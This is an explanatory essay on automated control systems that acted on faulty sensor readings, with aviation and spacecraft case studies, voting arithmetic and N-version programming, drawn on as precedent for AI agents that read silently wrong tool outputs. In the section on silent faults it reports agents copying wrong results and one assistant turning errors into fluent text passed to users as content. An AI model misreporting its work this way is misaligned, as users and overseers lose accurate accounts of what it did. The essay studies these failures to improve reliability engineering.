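# Automated control systems acting on faulty sensor readings as precedent for AI agents

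## Sensors, tool outputs and silent faults

An automated control system, such as a thermostat, autopilot, engine controller or spacecraft guidance computer, measures some quantity, compares it with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. A sensor that keeps sending wrong readings in the right format and at the right time is harder to detect than one that stops sending a signal. Aircraft, spacecraft and cars have acted on such readings, sometimes with fatal results. In response, engineers have added duplicate sensors, checks of whether a reading is possible, mathematical models that predict what a sensor should show, and safer operating modes for when an input can no longer be trusted.

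AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling programs, databases and web services, face a similar problem. A service can return a correctly formatted but false answer, and the agent may base the rest of its work on it.

### The control loop

In a heating system set to 21 °C, the thermometer is the sensor, the thermostat is the controller and the boiler is the actuator. When the thermometer reads 19 °C, the thermostat switches on the boiler because the reading is below the target. The room warms, the thermometer measures again, and the cycle repeats until the reading reaches 21 °C. Engineers call this a closed loop, or feedback loop, because the effect of each action comes back to the controller as a new measurement.

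Feedback lets a control loop correct many errors. If the boiler is weak or someone opens a window, the next reading shows the shortfall and the controller adds heat. Feedback can't correct an error in the thermometer, because the controller has access only to the reading and not to the temperature. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, the thermostat holds the reading at 21 and the room at 18. A more precise thermostat would only keep the room closer to 18.

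### Five ways for a reading to be wrong

Engineers sort sensor faults by how the error changes over time. The table shows five common patterns for a thermometer in a room that warms by one degree a minute.

| Fault | Pattern | Readings at minutes 0 to 5 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | reading equals the true temperature | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 |
| Bias | constant offset, here +3 | 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26 |
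| Drift | offset that grows, here by 0.5 a minute | 18, 19.5, 21, 22.5, 24, 25.5 |
| Stuck value | reading freezes, here after minute 2 | 18, 19, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Spike | one wild reading, then normal service | 18, 19, 20, 85, 22, 23 |
| Saturation | reading cannot pass a limit, here 21 | 18, 19, 20, 21, 21, 21 |

Every number in the table except the 85 is an ordinary room temperature, so nobody could identify the other wrong ones by looking at each reading alone. The patterns also cause different kinds of damage. With the thermostat set to 22, a thermometer that sticks at 20 or saturates at 21 keeps the boiler running indefinitely. A spike of 85 turns the boiler off for a minute, which hardly matters in a slow system but can matter a great deal where a single reading triggers an irreversible step. Drift is hard for maintenance staff to catch because a drifting sensor can pass its test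 on the day it is installed.

### Silent and announced faults

Faults in all five patterns can also be either announced or silent. An announced fault comes with a signal that something is wrong, such as an error message, a timeout or a flag that marks the data as invalid. A silent fault produces a wrong value without any such signal. The same physical defect can be either, depending on the equipment around it. For example, if a thermometer that can't read above 21 sends an "over range" flag with that reading, the fault is announced. Without the flag, the fault is silent, because the reading looks the same as a correct 21.

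The distinction applies almost unchanged to software tools. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, pointed out that most methods for helping language models recover from tool errors assumed that errors would come with an explicit signal. They gave models a deliberately broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, it might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25, with no warning. The models tended to copy the wrong result into their answers.

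In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested both kinds of fault in one experiment. Three of the four injected faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) gave the agent an error message. The fourth let the call succeed but altered the content, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silently altered value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, which makes the 58.8% less reassuring. Some of those reports were reasonable, because the test environments produced errors of their own.

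An agent can also turn an announced fault into a silent one. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant system in continuous use and found cases in which the language model turned an error into fluent, plausible text and delivered it to the user as content. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, yet people looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while most of the automated checks continued to show no problem. This is one researcher's account of one system, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. The mechanism has no obvious equivalent in a thermostat, which cannot replace a missing reading with plausible text.

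### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in and produces text, and it becomes an agent when ordinary software lets it act. In the usual cycle, as *SkVM* (2026) describes it, the model receives a task, reasons about what to do, issues a tool call, observes the result and reasons again, until the task is done. A tool call is a structured request to read a file, run a command or query a web service. The tool output is the data or text that comes back.

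The model has no direct access to these services. A program called the harness gives it a list of the available tools, runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and controls how much of the earlier conversation remains in the model's input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this as an equation in which an agent is a language model plus a harness.

The parallel with the control loop is then fairly direct.

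| Control loop | Aircraft example | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | vane that measures the angle of the airflow | tool output |
| Controller | flight control computer | model with its harness |
| Actuator | movable tail surface | the agent's actions, such as a booking, a payment, an edited file or a reported answer |
| New measurement | next vane reading | next tool output |

An AI agent's tools can serve as both sensors and actuators, because some calls only read information and others change something. A call that books a flight is an action, but the confirmation it returns is a new reading, which can also be wrong.

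Sources differ on which part of an AI agent corresponds to the controller. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) assigns the role to the harness alone, on the grounds that the model can correct itself only through feedback the harness constructs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) divides the work between the model, which reasons and proposes the next step, and the harness, which determines what the model sees, what it may do, and how the agent detects and repairs errors. The table follows the second account, since the model chooses the next action in most agents. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer can check tool outputs in the harness, where fixed code applies the check before the model reads them, or ask the model to do the checking.

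Language models can also supervise a control loop from outside it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes an industrial design in which a conventional controller runs the plant, and agents above it propose changes after a separate component has diagnosed a fault. A proposal takes effect only if it passes validation, and after a fixed number of failed attempts control goes to an engineered fallback.

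Several of the sensor faults have counterparts among tools. An old value from a cache, which Kraishan gives as a typical hazard, behaves like a stuck sensor. A service that never reports a total above its page size behaves like a saturated sensor, and a count that is always one too high has a bias. A wrong result that disappears on the next call resembles a spike. A filter that the service ignores fits none of the five patterns, because the size of the error depends on the query.

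### A vane and a catalogue

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX with 189 people on board crashed minutes after taking off from Jakarta. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives a difference of about 21° between the two vanes' readings, which was present during the take-off run and lasted until the recording ended. At one moment the left vane read 18° nose up and the right one 3° nose down. The left sensor had a silent bias because an earlier repair had left it out of calibration and the repairers did not detect the error.

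A reading of 18° is high, but a wing near the stall can reach that angle, so the value alone did not show that the reading was false. The controller was MCAS, an automatic function that moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down when the angle seemed too great. It relied on one vane and did not compare the reading with anything else, a flaw known as single-source dependence. In its review, the US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), stated that erroneous data from a single sensor activated MCAS, which then trimmed the aircraft nose down.

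The second case comes from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026). An API is the interface through which one program queries another. An agent has to count the samples in a catalogue that meet two conditions, such as having passed quality control and having come from a tumour. The documentation gives a slightly wrong name for one filter, and the agent uses it. The service does not recognise the name, so it drops that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. It returns the total in the usual format with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and the agent reports that total.

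Dip and colleagues found the same behaviour in real services. The gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information expects the condition "human" to be written inside the search text, in the database's own notation. When the condition was sent as a separate filter with a plausible but wrong name, the database ignored it and returned 37,885 records instead of the correct 1,567. Of 15 public research services that the team tested, 10 ignored at least one misnamed filter, and the inflated counts were about 1.6 to 691 times the correct number. The other five rejected the unknown filter with an error, which made the caller's mistake visible.

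In both cases, the value arrived through the normal channel, in the normal form, and within a range that its reader had no immediate reason to reject. Repeating the same reading or query would not have exposed either fault, since the vane stayed wrong for the whole flight and a service that ignores a filter today will ignore it again a second later. The evidence against each value comes from comparing it with other values, either from the vane on the other side of the aircraft's nose or from further queries to the catalogue service, whose counts have to be consistent with each other.

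However, the vane's error is easier to correct than the catalogue's. An engineer who knows the offset can subtract 21° to get a usable angle, but no single correction repairs a set of counts inflated by different factors. The catalogue error also has a less clear-cut origin. Sun and colleagues distinguish errors in the request, the surrounding information and the tool itself. The vane was simply out of calibration, but in the catalogue case the documentation misled the agent, the agent sent a bad request, and the service accepted it.

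### Earlier comparisons between such accidents and AI

Several writers have discussed the 737 MAX alongside AI systems and drawn different lessons from it. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, comes closest to the sensor problem. Tallam treats MCAS as a failure of alignment and autonomy, and rightly criticises its dependence on a single sensor for violating basic redundancy principles. Tallam also faults MCAS for being a fixed rule that cannot learn. This criticism is less convincing, because the redesign that the FAA approved used both angle-of-attack vanes and limited the system's commands without adding any learning. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list the accidents among the real-world failures in their chapter on data quality, lineage and provenance.

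Other sources focus on institutions rather than sensors. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) group the 737 MAX with the Challenger launch and Three Mile Island, and argue that AI developers face the same commercial pressure, false comfort from earlier successes and weakening outside oversight. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) opens with the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as an example of control software that its makers integrated and deployed without adequate review. It then discusses audits of how AI components fit together. *Flying Too High* (2024), an episode of the podcast *Cautionary Tales*, uses the loss of Air France 447 to argue that asking whether humans or computers are better is the wrong question.

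*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to apply safety engineering to agents. It draws on aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control to define twelve measures, and reports that across 15 models, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Its measure of fault robustness is an agent's accuracy under injected faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The paper's examples of faults are timeouts, error responses and malformed replies. In nearly all of these cases the agent receives some sign that something has failed, so it could score well while accepting every wrong value that arrived without one.

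Most of this writing concerns organisations, oversight or measurement. Much less of it concerns the protections against faulty readings, which are where replacing a conventional control system with a language model matters. A flight computer that rejects a reading under a fixed rule does not go on to use it. A language model can read a warning, mention it in its answer and still report the suspect number, as Dip and colleagues observed. Unlike a thermostat, it can also think of another way to find the correct value. The engineering question is therefore which lessons from faulty sensors still hold when a language model reads the input.

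## Redundant sensors and how voting fails

On the Lion Air 737 MAX, comparing the two vanes would have revealed the 21° difference between them, but not which vane was wrong. Two sensors are enough to detect a fault and switch off a function that depends on them. To keep operating with a correct value, a system usually needs at least three sensors and a rule for turning their readings into one. In engineering, redundancy means having more than one way to obtain the same quantity, and voting means using a fixed rule to pick one value from the results.

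### Choosing one value from three

Suppose an aircraft's true angle of attack is about 5° and three vanes measure it. In the table below, the majority rule averages two readings that are within 0.5° of each other. The outlier rule discards any reading more than 2° from the middle one and averages the rest.

| Readings (°) | Plain average | Majority | Middle value | Average without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
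| 5.0, 5.2, 12.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| −3.0, 5.0, 12.0 | 4.7 | none | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5.0, 12.0, 12.2 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 12.1 |

In the top row, one wrong vane reading pulls the plain average up by more than 2°, while the three voting rules all stay close to 5°. Majority voting suits results that can match exactly, such as a yes-or-no decision. Physical readings rarely match to the last digit, so majority voting on them needs a tolerance. Middle-value selection needs none, and a single faulty sensor can never push its result outside the range of the two good readings. Averaging without outliers evens out small differences between healthy sensors, but if the limit is too tight, the computer rejects correct readings, and if it is too loose, errors just under the limit get into the average.

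In the middle row, two vanes are wrong in opposite directions, so the middle value is still right. In the bottom row, the two wrong vanes agree, so all three voting rules give about 12°, and the outlier rule discards the only correct reading. It is impossible to determine from the readings alone whether the majority is correct.

### The arithmetic of two out of three

Let p be the probability that a given sensor is wrong, and assume that the three sensors fail independently. Two-out-of-three voting fails when at least two of them are wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of exactly two wrong sensors is 3p²(1 − p). The probability of three is p³. Together:

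3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.01 this comes to about 0.0003, so voting cuts the failure rate from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 3,400. The formula slightly overstates the failure rate for middle-value selection, which can survive two errors in opposite directions. The benefit also depends on how reliable the sensors are, since voting makes no difference at p = 0.5 and raises the failure rate when p is higher.

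Independence has a much larger effect on the result. Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three together, such as ice or a shared design error. This common-cause failure has a probability of 0.001, which voting does not reduce. Applying the formula to the remaining 0.009, which is independent, gives about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the figure for fully independent sensors, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of it.

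More sensors would barely help. With five sensors and a three-out-of-five vote, the probability of failure from independent faults drops below 0.00001, but the total probability of failure stays just above 0.001. When sensors share a cause of failure, the money is better spent on removing that cause or on a different kind of sensor.

### Frozen vanes on two Airbuses

Ice was a shared cause of this kind on two Airbus A320-family aircraft. Aircraft in this family have three angle-of-attack vanes, each connected to its own air data unit. Germany's air accident investigator, BFU (2015), described the family's voting rule in an interim report on the later event. The flight control computers compare all three angles and reject a unit whose angle is too far from the mean. Unless they have rejected unit 1 or unit 2, they use only those two in their calculations, and vane 3 serves as a check on them.

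The earlier aircraft, an A320, took off from Perpignan in southern France on 27 November 2008 for a check flight at the end of a lease. Three days earlier, according to FlightGlobal, a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors. At least two of them took in water, which froze at cruising altitude. France's accident investigator, BEA, states in its *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* that vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet and stayed still for the rest of the flight.

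The crew later slowed the aircraft to check the automatic protection against stalling. A wing needs a greater angle of attack to hold an aircraft up at low speed, but the two frozen vanes still showed the angle from the cruise. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that this disabled the protection. The crew kept slowing down, the aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died when it hit the sea.

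Under the family's rule, a working third vane could not have helped. The computers would have left its angle out of their calculations, and if it had differed enough from the frozen pair, they would have rejected its unit altogether. Voting was one of several causes. AIN's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) emphasises that the pilots improvised the test procedures, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that they lacked training for such flights and did the low-speed check at a relatively low altitude.

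Six years later the same kind of fault had the opposite effect and triggered the stall protection while the aircraft was flying normally. On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321, flight 1829, was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board when vanes 1 and 2 froze. The flight recorder shows them stuck at 4.2° and 4.6°, while Airbus's analysis gives a single value of 4.5°. These were normal angles for the climb. But the angle at which the stall protection takes over falls as Mach number rises, and by Mach 0.675 it had fallen to 4.2°, which was 0.3° below Airbus's value for the frozen vanes.

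When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, yet the rate of descent reached 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* puts the loss of height at about 4,000 feet. The dive began because the computers were using only vanes 1 and 2. They rejected the working third unit, and so removed the one correct angle from the comparison, only about a minute after the autopilot went off, when the captain was already recovering the aircraft.

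For most of the next hour the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The aircraft had automatically sent the three angles to the airline's technicians, who first suggested switching off unit 3, the one with the working vane, if necessary. The crew tried it, saw no change and switched it back on. After rechecking the angles, the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen and that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched it off, and with units 2 and 3 both out of use, the flight control system changed to a simpler mode called alternate law, which has no such stall protection. The crew no longer had to pull on the stick, the autopilot worked again, and they landed safely in Munich. Removing the stall protection solved the problem even though the remaining unit still had a frozen vane and the system had not found the correct angle.

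All three vanes had the same part number. The BFU and the manufacturer examined them and found no damage or contamination that would explain the freezing. In December 2014 Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if the problem recurred, and the European regulator, EASA, made the procedure mandatory through an emergency order. *AD 2015-0087* (2015) then superseded that order with a directive on replacing the sensors, to address the shared cause. Redundancy failed in a similar way on the Ariane 5 rocket, whose backup guidance unit was identical to the main one, and on Air France 447, which lost reliable readings from all three of its airspeed probes.

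### Qantas 72: one faulty unit out of three

Voting can also fail when two of the three sources are healthy. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, concluded in *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) that the unit had probably been labelling the value of one quantity as another. The unit flagged its attitude data as invalid but sent the false angles of attack as valid, so a single defect caused both reported and unreported faults.

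For most quantities, the A330's flight control computers used the middle of the three values. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the vanes were. Vane 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, the two right-hand vanes could both be off by a similar amount and outvote a more accurate left one. The designers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and added three safeguards:

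- The computers limited how fast the average could change.
- If vane 1 or 2 was too far from the middle of the three values, they ignored both and held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If any vane stayed too far from the middle value for more than 1 second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.

The flaw was that, when the hold ended, the computers used the current average of vanes 1 and 2 for one sample without limiting how fast the value could change or checking it against the third vane. This was safe for any single, continuous error, because an error that lasted through the whole 1.2-second hold would already have caused the computers to reject the unit at the 1-second mark. Two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart got past both the hold and the 1-second check. The table follows Airbus's simulation of the first dive.

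| Time from first spike | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | first spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Between the spikes | normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 s | normal again | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

An angle of 26° would mean a stall, so two protective functions together moved the elevators 10° nose-down. The limit on how fast the average could change then prolonged the error by slowing the return from 26° to the true angle. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's sidestick had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and people without seat belts hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused a second, milder dive.

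At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The ATSB found no other case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's path in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That rate was within the certification rules, which allowed a failure with effects this severe up to once in ten million flight hours.

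Plain middle-value selection would have ignored both spikes, because vanes 2 and 3 were working normally. It would also have brought back the sideslip problem the designers were trying to avoid. Airbus kept the average of vanes 1 and 2 but removed the 1.2-second hold. The new software added more checks that the three angles were consistent, and it rejected a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle oscillated (ATSB, 2011). Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled the other quantities from these units, extended the review to the A320 and A380, and revised its guidance for designers (ATSB, 2011).

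Airbus had recognised a different weakness when it developed the A330 and A340. If two angle readings were wrong by similar amounts at the same time, the computers would reject the correct one. Its engineers considered such a double failure "extremely improbable", meaning less than once in a billion flight hours. But seven weeks after Qantas 72, two vanes froze together on the A320 at Perpignan.

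### Do separately written programs fail independently?

The A330's computers were redundant too. Each had two channels that checked each other, and different teams had written the software for each channel from the same specification. After the first dive, the aircraft transferred control to another of its main computers, which produced the second dive because the flaw was in the rule and affected every channel that followed it.

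Redundant software therefore helps only to the extent that its versions differ. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and a vote is meant to hide any one version's mistakes. The expected gain depends on the versions failing independently, which the formula for three sensors also assumes of the sensors.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately but from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random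 inputs and compared each program's 241 yes-or-no results for each input with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. To test whether the programs failed independently, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number at 127. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

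Many of the shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form at one of the points is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Nobody had copied, and all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

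Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said it used "classroom programmers", a casual development process, too little testing and too small a problem, and that their own experiments, with stricter methods, had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those from the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are unrelated. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which involved one of the critics, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

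Knight and Leveson had the stronger statistical argument, since their critics offered no test in which independence held. The objection about students is stronger, but it doesn't show whether professionals would make fewer shared mistakes or more. One participant with over ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none. In a follow-up analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argued that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability such software needs.

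Voting still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they did not claim it was useless. A single program failed on average 70 times in 100,000, and a group of three failed 4 times in 100,000. With p set to the single-program average, 3p² − 2p³ would predict a group failure rate more than twenty times lower still.

AI coding tools have made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the agent or the programming language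 often made no difference, and many pairs of programs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting did not correct the mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as a typical program with the common fault.

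Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. These experiments tested programs that models write, not tool outputs that models read, but they suggest that several answers from one model should not be treated as independent votes.

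### What voting assumes

Voting works when the sources fail independently, their readings are comparable, and the rule for handling disagreement is sound. Frozen vanes failed together, so they were not independent. The positions of the A330's vanes made their readings harder to compare, and the workaround introduced an unsound rule for handling disagreement. An attacker who controls two of three sources can deliberately make them fail together.

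An agent can easily appear to have redundancy when it has none. In the catalogue case, a majority vote among three identical queries would confirm the inflated count. Two websites that copy from one database also count as a single source. Independent services may use different definitions or update at different times, so a disagreement between them can look like a fault when both are working correctly. Before counting votes, a designer has to find out where each answer comes from and whether the answers describe the same quantity.

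## Spacecraft lost to readings that looked valid

Voting and duplicate sensors protect against a faulty sensor, but they do little when the sensors work and the software misreads their signals. Europe lost the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and the Schiaparelli Mars lander in 2016 this way, and NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander the same way in 1999.

### Ariane 5: a diagnostic message used as flight data

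Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about half a minute after lift-off. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the official inquiry board's explanation. The rocket had two inertial reference units, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The main computer used the active unit's data to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles, and would switch to the backup if the active unit failed. Both units had the same hardware and software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

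Each unit calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large, and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to respond to any error of this kind by reporting the failure on the data bus, saving the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

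The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern to the main computer, which used it as flight data. The computer calculated a large attitude error that did not exist and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct it. The rocket turned so sharply that its angle of attack passed 20° and the boosters tore away from the main stage.

| Seconds from ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | Both units enter flight mode, with 50 seconds of alignment still to run |
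| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | Standby unit shuts down |
| About 36.75 | Active unit shuts down and sends the diagnostic pattern |
| 37 to 39 | Nozzles swing to their limits and the rocket veers off course |
| 39 | Rocket breaks up, which triggers its self-destruct system |
| 47 | Alignment would have ended |

The failed conversion belonged to the alignment function, which had no use in flight and would have switched itself off ten seconds later. Alignment takes place on the launch pad, where the unit works out which way is down and which way is north, assuming the rocket is standing still. Ariane 4 kept the function running after lift-off in case controllers stopped the countdown in its last few seconds. This was rare, but a fresh alignment would then take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss a short launch window. Leaving the function on for 50 seconds gave the ground equipment time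 to regain control without losing the alignment. Ariane 4 needed this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and never needed it, but the project kept the feature so that both rockets could share the same software.

The engineers left the conversion unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Their analysis identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they judged these to be either physically limited or within a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so a reviewer who compared the code with the specification would have found no conflict.

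The same omission weakened the tests. Nobody ran a unit through a simulated Ariane 5 flight, and the full simulations of the flight control system used software models in place of the real units. The project team had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified and partly because the test electronics could not match their precision. Lions accepted that these arguments were technically valid but concluded that testing with the real units could have revealed the failure. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by running the units' software with the actual trajectory.

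A check in the main computer could have distinguished a diagnostic pattern from an attitude and so prevented the violent turn, but it could not have saved the flight, because by then neither unit was supplying an attitude. Handling the error where it arose would have been more useful. If the program had replaced the oversized number with 32,767 and continued, the error would have been harmless, since nothing in flight depended on the alignment result.

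Lions also recommended that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". That would have worked here because both units were still healthy. As a general rule, though, it should also require a warning that the best estimate may be wrong. Otherwise it will hide faults that the sensor would have reported.

### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal stored for a minute

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. As planned, it stopped transmitting before it entered the atmosphere, but it never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board concluded that the descent engines had probably shut down about 40 metres above the ground.

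Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. However, the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal contact.

The software had two protections against false signals. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and required two consecutive contact readings before it recorded a touchdown. At 40 metres, it tested each sensor and ignored any that still showed contact. The flaw was that once two consecutive contact readings had set the variable storing the result to "true", no instruction ever set it back to "false".

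| Stage | Sensor reading | Stored touchdown state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | no contact | false | none |
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m | brief contact signal | true | none, because engine shutdown is not yet enabled |
| Descent to 40 m | no contact | true | none |
| At 40 m | no contact | true | sensor passes its test and the engines stop |

The sensor passed the test at 40 metres because its reading was correct then, but the shutdown command used a stored state from about a minute earlier. JPL calculated that the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at 20 to 22 metres per second. Engineers fixed the flaw on the next lander, planned for 2001, by adding one line of code that set the stored state to "false" before each new comparison.

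The flaw took effect only if the false signal was read twice. Readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not be read twice, and one of 20 milliseconds or longer always would be. For lengths in between, the outcome depended on when the signal began. If every starting moment is equally likely, such a signal lasting d milliseconds has a probability of (d − 10)/10 of being read twice, or 60% for a signal of 16 milliseconds.

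In tests on a development model and the flight legs, the signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Because the development model's legs had been through many tests, engineers also unfolded the 2001 lander's legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. Each test produced one signal longer than 20 milliseconds, which would have stopped the engines. JPL found that two legs would have recorded a touchdown in the second test, so even a two-out-of-three vote would not have prevented the shutdown.

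This is strong evidence of what would have happened if the lander reached 40 metres in working order, but there is no evidence that it did. To save money, the project had decided to pay only for things that helped the lander reach the surface safely, so it left out radio transmissions during the descent. JPL listed seven plausible causes, including loss of control, a heat shield punctured by a micrometeoroid, and ground too rough or steep for landing. The board had little doubt about the engine shutdown but could not rule out the others. A separate review, NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* (2000), similarly concluded that if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, they almost certainly shut down early.

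The project had several chances to find the flaw. A test on 16 June 1997 showed that unfolding a leg could produce a false signal. Two weeks later, a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent and nobody discussed the test result. The system requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data until late in the descent, but the software specification omitted this rule, so nobody tested for it. The specification did include a requirement to start reading the sensors early to keep the processor's workload steady. As a result, the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded.

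In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors had been miswired because of an error in a drawing, and no signal appeared. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again. Another test simulated a sensor stuck on, which the software correctly ignored. This gave the engineers confidence in the design, although a brief false signal, unlike a stuck sensor, would no longer show contact at 40 metres.

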